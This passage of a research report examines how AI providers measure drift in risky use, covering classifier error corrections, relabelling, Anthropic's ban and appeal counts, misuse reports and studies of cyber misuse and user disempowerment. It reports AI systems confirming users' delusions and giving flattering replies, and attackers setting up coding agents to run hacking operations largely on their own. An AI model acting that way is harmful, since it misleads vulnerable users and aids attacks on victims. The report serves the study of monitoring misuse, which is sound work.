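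Adler's objection is correct about drift, because a single estimate can't show whether anything has changed. OpenAI said its newer model gave 65% to 80% fewer undesirable replies than the August version, but that figure measures the model's behaviour, not how many users were in distress. The company does not appear to have answered Adler directly. It may have had no earlier rates to publish. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at one stage looked for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for self-harm or distress.

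OpenAI has since published at least two updates on this work, neither of which gives a new rate. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and mentioned new tests that simulate long conversations. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next, so that ChatGPT can recognise a risk that no single conversation reveals. If OpenAI also gave such notes to the classifier that measures prevalence, the classifier would probably find more cases, and the measured rate would rise even if the true rate had not changed. OpenAI had said in the October post that future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones". A quarterly series of the kind Adler wants would be useful only if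 OpenAI also made its measurements comparable over time.

### Correcting for known errors

A provider that knows its classifier's error rates can work backwards from the flagged rate. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $r$ the sensitivity, $f$ the false positive rate and $p$ the flagged rate. Flags come from risky conversations, which make up a share $\theta$ of the total, and from harmless ones, which make up $1-\theta$:

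$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (r-f)\,\theta$$

Subtracting $f$ from both sides and dividing by $r-f$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the invented service, it gives (0.10% − 0.055%) / (90% − 0.055%), or 0.05%, which is the true rate.

The formula is exact, but at low rates the corrected rate depends heavily on $f$. Suppose staff read 10,000 harmless conversations and find that the classifier flagged six of them. The estimate of $f$ is 0.06%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.022% to 0.13%. The low end implies a true rate of 0.087%, and the high end implies a true rate below zero. The provider therefore can't rule out that every flag is false, even after 10,000 readings. Sensitivity matters much less, since raising it from 80% to 100% only lowers the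 corrected rate from 0.056% to 0.045%.

Reading 100,000 conversations would narrow the range to roughly 0.03% to 0.065%. But staff who had read that many could simply count the risky ones and get a slightly narrower range.

A weak classifier also makes the corrected estimate less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate's variance is proportional to $1/(r-f)^2$, where $r$ is the sensitivity and $f$ is the false-positive rate. If false positives are rare, the variance is about 20 times as large at a sensitivity of 20% as at 90%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions, and gives about 20% as a rough illustration of the check's sensitivity. At that sensitivity, a flagged rate of 10% could mean a true rate of around 50%. The check flagged nothing in one set of conversations, which left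 no signal to correct.

The correction is most dangerous for detecting drift when the error rates are out of date. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a version of it partly because its assumptions can hold even when the data used to measure the errors differ from the data under study. They hold if only the share of risky conversations has changed. But the false positive rate is an average over many kinds of harmless conversation, and the mix of those changes too. Suppose that conversations about fantasy games, like the ones Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged, make up 1% of traffic at the invented service, and that its classifier flags 5% of them. They account for 0.05 percentage points of the false positive rate, and everything else accounts for 0.005. If the games double in popularity, the false positive rate goes from 0.055% to about 0.105%, and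 the flagged rate rises by half, from 0.1% to 0.15%, with no new risk and no change to the classifier. If the provider then applies the correction with the old value of $f$, it will conclude that the true rate has more than doubled, from 0.05% to 0.106%.

Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate. They correct it when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between machine and human labels comes close to the smallest change they want to detect. At the invented service, the false positive rate is more than half of the measured rate, so the measured rate would need correcting from the start. Correcting for errors substantially reduced the estimated rate of each of the four kinds of vulnerability measured in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 British police incident logs.

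### Adding a small number of human labels

The easiest check is to read the flagged conversations. On the day the flagged rate reaches 0.15%, staff can read all 150 flagged conversations. If they confirm that about 95 are risky, risky use has probably grown, and if they confirm about 45, the classifier is making more false flags. Staff don't need to know the classifier's sensitivity to use this check, as long as it hasn't changed.

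Reading only the flagged conversations can't establish the true rate, because it doesn't show how many risky conversations the classifier missed. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested detectors of psychological risk on several collections of chats. The paper acknowledges that it can't estimate recall or prevalence, because people labeled only the responses that the detectors had flagged. Finding missed conversations takes a lot of reading. At the invented service, five of the 99,900 unflagged conversations each day are risky, so staff would have to read about 20,000 for each one they found.

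Prediction-powered estimation combines a large set of machine labels with a small random sample that people have also labelled. As *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recounts, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and later added a tuning parameter, $\lambda$. Let $\hat y$ be 1 if the classifier flags a conversation and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y$ be the human label in the same form. With $N$ conversations that only the classifier has labelled and $n$ that both have, the estimate is

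$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - \lambda\hat y_i\right)$$

In the basic version, $\lambda = 1$, so the first term is the share of conversations the classifier flags, and the second is the average of staff's judgments minus the classifier's. Suppose the classifier flags 0.10% of 100,000 conversations. In a separate random sample of 10,000, it flags 12, while staff judge six to be risky. The second term is (6 − 12) / 10,000, or −0.06%, so the estimate is 0.10% − 0.06% = 0.04%.

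The method is unbiased however bad the classifier is, as long as the human labels are right and the sample is random. If fantasy games double in popularity, the extra false flags appear in both terms and cancel out on average. The provider has to keep collecting human labels, however, because last month's sample can't reveal this month's errors. (*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* builds its alarm on estimates of this kind.)

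An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In the running example, 10,000 human labels alone would give the true rate to within about 0.044 percentage points, and adding the classifier with $\lambda = 1$ widens that margin to 0.052. The classifier is wrong in 60 of every 100,000 conversations, while only 50 are risky, so its errors vary more than the labels do. Setting $\lambda$ to about 0.4 narrows the margin to 0.035 points, but the rate itself is only 0.05%, and a comparison of two such days would detect a doubling only about half the time.

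It's more efficient to read a larger share of the flagged conversations than of the others, then weight the results to compensate. Staff could read all 100 flagged conversations and a random 5,000 of the others, counting each of those 5,000 as about 20. The margin falls to about 0.024 percentage points with half as many readings. But the estimate can jump from one day to the next. On most days the 5,000 contain no risky conversation and the estimate is about 0.045%. On roughly one day in five they contain one, which raises the estimate by 0.02 points. The usual formulas for confidence intervals assume that estimates vary more smoothly. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which tested a related method, reports severe undercoverage on a dataset of rare events, meaning that its intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. Combining several weeks of labels would help,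 but the answer would take longer.

Pinterest uses unequal sampling on a larger scale. Dobi and colleagues are more likely to sample an item if many people saw it or if an existing safety model gave it a high risk score, and they then weight the results to correct for this. The risk scores increased the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times. But relying too heavily on the scores when choosing the sample can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives another example, in which extreme sampling probabilities made a targeted sample less informative than a uniform one.

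Every conversation must also have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) points out that keyword search breaks this rule. If staff look only at conversations that contain certain words, no weighting can account for the ones that express the same thing differently.

All of these methods assume that the human labels are correct. If reviewers labeled one in 1,000 harmless conversations as risky, an estimate based only on human labels at the invented service would be about 0.15%, three times the true rate. Mistakes are probably more common than that on subjective questions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) had people and a language model label chats from users who reported psychological harm. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the people scored 0.45 with each other on whether the chatbot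 had misrepresented its abilities, and the language model scored 0.08 with the human majority. Having three people vote removes many careless errors, but it doesn't resolve cases where the definition is unclear.

### Replacing the classifier without breaking the series

Providers often replace classifiers, since newer models are usually cheaper or better, and even a change of threshold can create a false trend. Stamatis and colleagues ran their classifier four times on each conversation. In September 2025 they counted a conversation as flagged if any run flagged it, and got 576 out of 10,000. In December they required at least three runs and got 224. Only 258 of the September conversations had been flagged in at least three runs. Under the December rule, the count therefore fell by about 13%, which is small enough to be chance, rather than by the 61% obtained from comparing the original counts.

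When the invented service changes its classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same conversations for several weeks. Suppose that on an average day the old version flags 100 conversations and the new one flags 150, with 80 flagged by both. Staff need to read only the 90 flagged by just one version, because the shared flags add equally to both versions' totals. If they find four risky conversations among the 70 that only the new version flagged, and one among the 20 that only the old version flagged, then the new version finds three more risky conversations a day and makes 47 more false flags.

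Dividing all later figures by 1.5 makes them match the old series only while the true rate stays the same, because most of the added flags are false and don't grow with it. If the true rate rose to 0.106%, the old classifier would flag 150 a day and the new one, with a sensitivity of 96%, about 204. Dividing 204 by 1.5 gives 136, so the adjusted series would show a rise of 36% instead of the 50% the old one would have shown.

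Relabelling stored samples avoids the conversion. The provider runs the new classifier on conversations from earlier months and replaces the old labels, so that the whole series comes from one classifier. Dobi and colleagues periodically relabel past content because their policies and prompts change as well as their models. They also record which version of the model, prompt and policy produced each label. If users have deleted some of the stored conversations, the provider should compare the two classifiers only on those that remain, or it will mistake the effect of the deletions for a difference between the classifiers.

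A fixed reference set is a collection of conversations that people have carefully labeled and that the provider regularly runs through the classifier. Because the conversations never change, any lasting change in the results must come from the classifier. This is particularly useful when another company supplies the underlying model and may update it. To avoid such updates, Dobi and colleagues where possible use a pinned version, which the supplier has agreed not to change. They found that sensitivity differed by more than ten percent between individual models, and they test every update before relying on it.

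The set needs many harmless conversations, because even with 10,000, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.055% to 0.105% would add only about five flags. The provider can make the set more sensitive by including harmless conversations that past classifiers wrongly flagged, but the error rate on such a set will be much higher than in ordinary traffic, so the provider can't use that rate in the Rogan–Gladen formula. The set also becomes less representative as people find new uses for the model and new ways of describing old ones. A classifier can keep a perfect score on last year's conversations while making more errors on this year's, so the provider also needs fresh random samples with human labels.

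## What do providers' ban counts and misuse reports show?

Providers rarely publish a flagged rate. They more often publish counts of enforcement actions, such as account bans, and reports on a few striking cases. Ban counts don't measure the rate of misuse, which is the share of accounts or conversations that break the rules, whether or not the provider notices them. A provider that gets better at catching people may ban more of them even while misuse is falling.

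### From a flag to a ban

The process usually starts with a classifier. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the company can run several classifiers at once, each a version of Claude that looks for a particular kind of violation during the conversation. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material and accepts reports from users. According to its help page, it may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, signing up from a country where it doesn't offer Claude, or breaking its terms of service. The user can then log in and fill out an appeal form, and staff may investigate further.

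OpenAI has explained more about how it decides whether flagged activity leads to a ban. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss it, pass it on for closer review or decide that it breaks the rules. When a violation warrants a ban, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts, and it notifies the police if there is an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 describes an automated system for repeated violations, which records each account's violations, sends warnings and can lead to the loss of the account. A person reviews any appeal.

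Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, also looks for repetition. Microsoft says that classifiers first grade harmful prompts and replies by severity, and that a second stage uses the results to find patterns of abuse.

A provider's ban count depends partly on how many violations lead to a ban. Suppose a service bans an account after three confirmed violations in a month, and 10,000 accounts reach that number. If another 15,000 accounts have exactly two violations, lowering the limit to two would raise the number of bans to 25,000 without any change in what users do.

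OpenAI publishes few figures that would help an outsider follow this process. For January to June 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC and counts of government requests for data, but no total for bans or appeals. Its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes the methods and possible penalties but has no counts.

OpenAI publishes detailed figures on its enforcement in the EU, but they are easy to misread. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several actions, each counted separately, and that warnings are listed under suspensions. The suspension total therefore includes people who only received a warning. OpenAI also cautions that the figures may not be comparable between periods, because products, policies and measurement methods change.

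The EU also requires a count of users. Search Engine Journal reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. This figure could be used to calculate a ban rate if OpenAI published a count of bans for the same users.

### Anthropic's half-yearly counts

Of these companies, only Anthropic appears to publish its total number of bans regularly. On its Transparency Hub, which it updates about every six months, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 for the first half of 2025. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and in July, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

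| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's latest ban total is nearly eight times the previous one, and the company doesn't appear to have explained why. In its July update, it doesn't give the number of users, break down the bans by reason or mention any change in detection.

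It helps to write the number of bans as

$$B = N m d + E$$

where $N$ is the number of accounts, $m$ is the share of them that break a rule, $d$ is the share of those that the provider finds and bans, and $E$ is the number of bans made by mistake. Only $m$ is a rate of misuse, and Anthropic publishes only $B$.

Suppose the invented service has 50 million accounts, and 0.2% of them, or 100,000, break a rule. If it finds 30% of these, it bans 30,000 accounts. Later it has 150 million accounts, and better classifiers find 80% of the offenders. If 0.2% of accounts still break a rule, there are 300,000 offenders and 240,000 bans, eight times as many bans as before. If the share of offenders had halved to 0.1%, bans would still have quadrupled.

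The number of banned accounts can also grow when the number of people behind them doesn't. Someone who opens a new account after each ban may be counted several times. If the provider gets quicker at finding these replacements and the person keeps opening them, bans will rise even though the person's behavior hasn't changed.

Anthropic's total also includes bans for breaking rules that aren't about harmful use, such as when a student in an unsupported country asks Claude for help with homework. The first two editions mentioned only violations of the usage policy. The January 2026 edition added the terms of service and the policy on supported regions, so the 690,000 and the 1.45 million may not cover the same kinds of ban. But the last two editions use the same wording, so a change of definition is a less likely explanation for the eightfold jump. Instead, the number of people using Claude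 from unsupported countries, or Anthropic's effort to find them, may have grown a great deal.

Bans for location can also remove people who do serious harm. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators of a Russian propaganda campaign hid their location because OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia. Subtracting every location ban from Anthropic's total would remove some misuse along with harmless use such as homework. Without a breakdown of the total by reason, no one can tell how much of the rise came from harmful use.

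For the same reasons, the fall from 1.1 million bans to 690,000 in early 2025 isn't evidence that misuse fell by 37%.

### What the appeals add

The share of bans that led to an appeal has been fairly steady, at between 3% and 5%, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% in late 2025 to 11% in early 2026. With tens of thousands of appeals in each period, chance would normally move this share by less than a quarter of a percentage point, so there was a change in the bans, the people who appealed or the way staff judged the appeals.

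The new bans may have been less accurate. If 1.45 million of the bans in early 2026 were like those of the previous half-year, with the same 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successes, then the other 9.95 million led to 346,000 appeals, of which about 40,300 succeeded. That is a success rate of 12%, three and a half times the earlier rate. A new detection method that caught many more accounts but made more mistakes would produce this result. So would giving users the benefit of the doubt more often on appeal, even if the original bans were just as accurate as before.

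Mistakes are unlikely to account for most of the rise in bans. Successful appeals amount to only 0.4% of all bans in early 2026. This probably understates the errors, because many people whom Anthropic wrongly banned won't have bothered to appeal. But even if 11% of all the bans were mistaken, the same share as among the appeals, that would be about 1.2 million accounts, leaving 10 million others. (Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous period, so these percentages are approximate.)

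Anthropic's child-safety figures have grown even faster, and it gives some of the detail about them that it omits for bans. It reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025, and made 15,079 reports in early 2026. For the first two periods, Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images. From late 2025 it also mentioned classifiers, which can recognise abuse images that aren't already known.

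The classifiers weren't the main cause of the increase. In Anthropic's breakdown for 2026, hash matching led to 12,614 of the reports and the classifier for new material led to only 2,018. The switch from counting pieces of content to counting reports probably matters little, since OpenAI's figures for the same six months are nearly equal, at 126,226 pieces and 126,597 reports. The remaining explanations include more users, more uploaded images, larger databases and more offending. A similar breakdown of the 11.4 million bans would eliminate some of the explanations, though it wouldn't provide a rate of misuse.

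To estimate the rate itself, Anthropic would need a random sample that included accounts it later banned, and a method that stayed the same across periods.

### How investigators choose their cases

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft also publish reports on how criminals, governments and others misuse AI. These reports contain much more detail than ban counts, but investigators choose which cases to include, often because the cases are unusual.

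Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. In an earlier edition, Anthropic (2025) credited a dedicated team that investigates sophisticated cases in depth. Anthropic found the 832 accounts in a separate study of cyber misuse through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so they were not a random sample of users either.

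The September report describes two main trends in cyberattacks. Individuals now run campaigns against many victims, which would have required a skilled team a year earlier, and AI does more of the work, while people choose the targets and review the stolen data. Anthropic says that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations in the report. However, Anthropic chose which cases to describe, so these operations could be a very small share of all the cyber misuse on its service.

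Selecting cases for novelty can exaggerate a real trend. Suppose investigators at the invented service uncover 200 operations in each half of a year, and five of them use autonomous AI agents in the first half and ten in the second. If each report describes the ten most novel operations, and the use of agents is the main novelty, agents will appear in half of the first report's cases and all of the second's. Readers might conclude that most operations now use agents, when the share that do has doubled from 2.5% to 5%.

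Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards against it. The safeguards may well have worked, but attackers might also have used those models less, or in ways that investigators didn't notice. Finding no cases doesn't show which of these happened.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) draws on a wider range of evidence and covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools. CyberInsider reports that it combines investigations of security breaches, Google's tracking of known attackers and activity that Google's platform defences detected. In less than six hours, one group used several AI agents to build and launch a large operation to steal login details.

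The language in Google's reports became stronger over the year. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote of "early indicators" and proofs of concept. By May, the group described a shift to "industrial-scale" use, and in the title of its November report it wrote that activity by AI agents "crosses a significant threshold". This threshold appears to be a judgment about what attackers can now do, rather than a numerical cutoff for a measured rate. The evidence also can't show whether the mix of uses on Gemini changed, because it includes attacks that used other companies' models.

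Microsoft (2026) similarly says in its *Digital Defense Report* that AI agents are beginning to automate more of the stages of an attack. The report covers July 2025 to June 2026, and Microsoft says it processes more than 165 trillion security signals a day. *Defending against AI-fueled cyberattacks requires focus on identity, data governance, Microsoft says* (Geller, 2026) gives automated ransomware attacks as an example. Microsoft's signals come from defending computers, email and accounts, so they are good evidence about attacks on its customers, but they don't measure what share of requests to an AI model are malicious.

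The previous year's edition included a count that looks more like a measure of drift. Microsoft identified more than 200 pieces of AI-generated content from hostile states in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024 and over ten times as many as in July 2023, according to California Insider's *Microsoft* article. The article doesn't say how much content Microsoft examined each month. If the company examined four times as much in 2025 as in 2024, it could have found four times as many examples with no change in their frequency. Even if AI-generated content became four times as common, hostile states may have produced the same amount of propaganda and used AI to write more of it.

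OpenAI's latest reports put less emphasis on new kinds of attack. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying it was most struck by how they "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". AI made some of the work easier. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published in August 2026, covers a single campaign with fairly small audiences. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the campaign was significant more for the infrastructure it had built than for the audience it reached. The infrastructure is a good reason to publish the case, but a monitor that counted conversations would have given it little weight.

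OpenAI's view doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. The October and August reports concern propaganda, while Anthropic's strongest claims concern hacking, and AI may have changed one more than the other.

### What the cases can support

A well-documented case proves that a kind of misuse is possible and that somebody has tried it. It can also show how much harm resulted and help a provider define a new category for its usage classifier. Several companies with different sources of evidence now describe attackers who use AI agents for whole stages of an operation, so there is little reason to doubt that this happens. Their agreement is weaker evidence that it has become common, because they all have reasons to report new and serious cases.

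The date of a report doesn't reliably indicate when the activity began. Antoniuk writes that the Iranian campaign's earliest known article appeared in July 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI published its findings. If investigators find more long-running operations in one year than in the year before, misuse will appear to surge that year, though it may have risen much earlier or not at all.

A provider can also lose track of misuse that continues elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. If a group moves half of its work from ChatGPT to another model, OpenAI will record less misuse even though the group does as much harm as before. In a case from Anthropic's September report, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks. A count based on accounts could list that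 company as an offender, even though it was a victim.

### Has any provider published a rule for raising an alarm?

None of the four companies appears to have published a rule for deciding when usage has changed, such as a threshold for a rise in a particular kind of use, or a false alarm rate for such a threshold. Companies that run large services normally monitor for sudden changes, so these four may have internal rules, but outsiders can't assess how well any such rules work.

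Companies use the EU's reporting template to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that experts regularly check the work of its human reviewers, and that a new version of its moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test of how well it balances precision against sensitivity. OpenAI didn't give either version's score or the error rate.

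Social media companies have published somewhat more. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, up from 99.12% in the previous six months. If that rate applies to the 27.8 million items TikTok removed, about 220,000 removals were mistaken. The rate measures moderation decisions, so it doesn't show whether users were posting more harmful material.

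X, formerly Twitter, describes a check that is closer to change detection because it uses a baseline. After launching an automated moderation system, X watches for "significant spikes or dips against the volume we established during sizing", and for significant changes in the rates of complaints and reversed decisions. But X doesn't give a number for "significant" there, so outsiders can't calculate how often the check would raise a false alarm or how large a change it would miss.

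Companies have a plausible reason to keep some thresholds secret, because a person who knew exactly how many violations lead to a ban could stay just below the limit. Disclosing a threshold for the whole population is less of a problem. Someone who controls a handful of accounts would gain little from knowing that the invented service sounds an alarm when 130 of 100,000 sampled conversations are flagged, though this knowledge might help a group large enough to affect the total.

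Regulators may learn more than the public does. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Pinsent Masons, such services must undergo independent audits every year, and regulators can force them to provide data. An auditor could ask OpenAI what size of change its monitoring would detect, and how quickly.

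## Has use been shown to drift toward higher risk?

Use has not been conclusively shown to drift toward higher risk. Anthropic has published rising figures for dangerous hacking activity on Claude and for conversations that could undermine a user's judgment. Several sources also suggest that people are handing more work to AI agents, models that can act through software tools. Some of these rises are far too large to be due to chance, but changes in the models, in detection or in who was included in the data could explain at least part of each rise.

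### Accounts banned for cyber misuse

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

The score runs from 0 to 100 and is a sum of three parts:

$$S = T + V + I$$

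$T$ (threat), worth up to 35 points, covers how clear the person's intent is, how skilled they are and how they try to avoid detection. $V$ (vulnerability), also worth up to 35, covers how much the model could help with the requested harm and how the person uses it. Among the types of use, the programming interface and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, score highest. $I$ (impact), worth up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences, based on scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers and on investigators' assessments.

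Security analysts traditionally multiply these factors, so a zero for any of them makes the score zero. Guru and colleagues add them because they want to notice, for example, someone who has built working malware but isn't known to have used it. If that person got 25 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and none for impact, the sum would be 50 and the product would be zero. The disadvantage is that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so higher scores don't necessarily mean more damage.

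The difference of 22.6 percentage points between the two halves of the year is large enough that chance is not the main worry. If each half had 416 accounts, the standard error would be about 3.4 points, so the difference would be about 6.7 standard errors. With an uneven split of 200 and 632, it would still be 5.8. Some people probably ran several accounts, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests, but even if everyone had four accounts with identical scores, the difference would be about 3.4 standard errors.

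The way Guru and colleagues selected accounts is a bigger problem. They chose these 832 from a larger number of banned accounts because these had enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Investigators probably learn most about the cases they consider serious. If they investigated more of those cases in the second half of the year, or got better at it, the share of serious cases would rise even if the attackers were the same. Selection would explain the whole rise only if a higher-risk account's chance of entering the study, relative to a lower-risk account's, grew to about two and a half times what it had been. That would be a big change within a year, but Anthropic's total bans more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2025, so its detection may have changed a lot too.

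Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection "may have contributed to this increase" from 33% to 56%. Anthropic's shorter account, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), reports the increase without that caveat.

The score can also rise when people ask for the same things. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November. Someone who made the same request before and after these releases could score higher the second time, because $V$ depends on what the model can do. The risk might really be greater, but this wouldn't be usage drift because the model would have caused the increase. A change to the safety classifiers could similarly change $I$, which would be measurement drift.

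If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both halves, the average has to rise by only 0.58 standard deviations for the share above the line to grow from 33.5% to 56.1%. If the standard deviation were 10 points, that would be a rise of about six points out of 100.

The best evidence that attackers changed their behaviour is the change in the techniques they used. From the first half to the second, account discovery (looking for valid accounts inside a network) rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of malware and similar tools by 12%. This suggests that they moved from preparing attacks to working inside victims' networks. But these changes are small compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the share of higher-risk accounts, and the median account used 16 techniques in both periods.

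The strongest marker of a high score was lateral movement, which means going from one computer to another inside a network, but only 54 accounts used Claude for it. Even if all 54 belonged to the second half, they would be 13% of it, too few to account for a rise of 22.6 points. Either many small changes in technique added up, or much of the rise came from other parts of the score. Average values of $T$, $V$ and $I$ for each half would help settle this, but Guru and colleagues don't appear to have published them.

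Counting techniques can also miss high-risk use. A spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It received the maximum score of 100 largely because the attackers had set up Claude Code to carry out most of the operation itself. ATT&CK has no entry for an AI that runs an attack, so a monitor that sorts activity by ATT&CK category could miss a shift toward this kind of misuse.

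### Conversations that could distort a user's judgment

Sharma and colleagues studied a risk to users themselves. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, or their judgments or actions don't reflect their own values. A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the study measures the potential for disempowerment.

A conversation has reality distortion potential if it could lead the user to believe something false, such as when Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. It has value judgment distortion potential if the user hands over moral judgments, for example by repeatedly asking Claude whether they are a good person. It has action distortion potential if the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express their own values, such as what to say to a partner in a quarrel.

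A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on each measure, from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these approximate rates for 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
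| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Signs that the harm had happened were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it. In 0.018%, the user appeared to have acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

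The severe rates are less certain than their narrow statistical margins suggest. When people checked the classifier, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of theirs. That measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement, and moderate reality distortion is about five times as common as severe. If the classifier wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe rate.

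To measure change over time, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary conversations. They drew about 43,000 from each month from October 2024 through October 2025, plus 6,475 from part of November, for a total of 563,612. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025.

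Unlike in the cyber study, the same classifier rated the conversations from every month, so a new classifier can't have caused the rise. Chance can't have caused it either, because with 43,000 conversations it would normally move a rate of 3% by less than 0.2 percentage points.

A shift toward riskier subjects explains only part of the increase, because the rate of disempowerment potential also rose within the six riskiest subjects. The rate probably rose within software development too, because that subject's share of rated conversations fell over the year, and its rate tended to be higher in months when its share was smaller (a correlation of −0.92). The strength of that correlation isn't remarkable, since any two steady trends over the same fourteen months will be strongly correlated. But a rise in both software development and mental health suggests a cause that acts across subjects,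 such as a change in Claude's replies or in the people who leave ratings.

The study's monthly figures can be used to estimate how much of the rise came from users having fewer failed tasks to complain about. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 24.3% of the total in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If there were 1,000 ratings at first, and complaints fell from 243 to 147 while the 757 positive ratings stayed the same, the total would drop to 904. The share of any group of conversations that stayed the same size would then grow by about 11%, for instance from 3% to 3.3%. Between May and June 2025, when the sharp increase began, positive ratings only rose from 81.5% to 82.3% of the total, so fewer complaints probably explain little of that increase. The people who leave positive ratings may still have changed, which can't be determined from these figures.

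A change in Claude's behaviour could also explain the rise. Reality distortion is defined mostly by what Claude does, so more flattering replies could raise its rate even if users hadn't changed. But the rate of action distortion, which is defined mostly by what the user does, rose as well. So did the share of users who seemed vulnerable, which depends least on the model. Moderate vulnerability rose more than any other background factor in the study, reaching about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025. These increases make a change among users more plausible.

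Several explanations remain possible. More of the people who rated conversations may have been in difficulty, or people may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about problems they already had. Sharma and colleagues doubt that users' lives became so much harder in a year. Because the rise began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued over several months, they also conclude that the new models can't be the whole explanation. A gradual rise fits better with people changing their habits, but they could have changed them in response to the new models.

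### From asking questions to delegating tasks

The Signals labels divide ChatGPT messages into "asking", "doing" (having the model produce something or perform a task) and "expressing". OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes a shift toward doing, but its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work. That difference could exist even if use in both settings had not changed in years.

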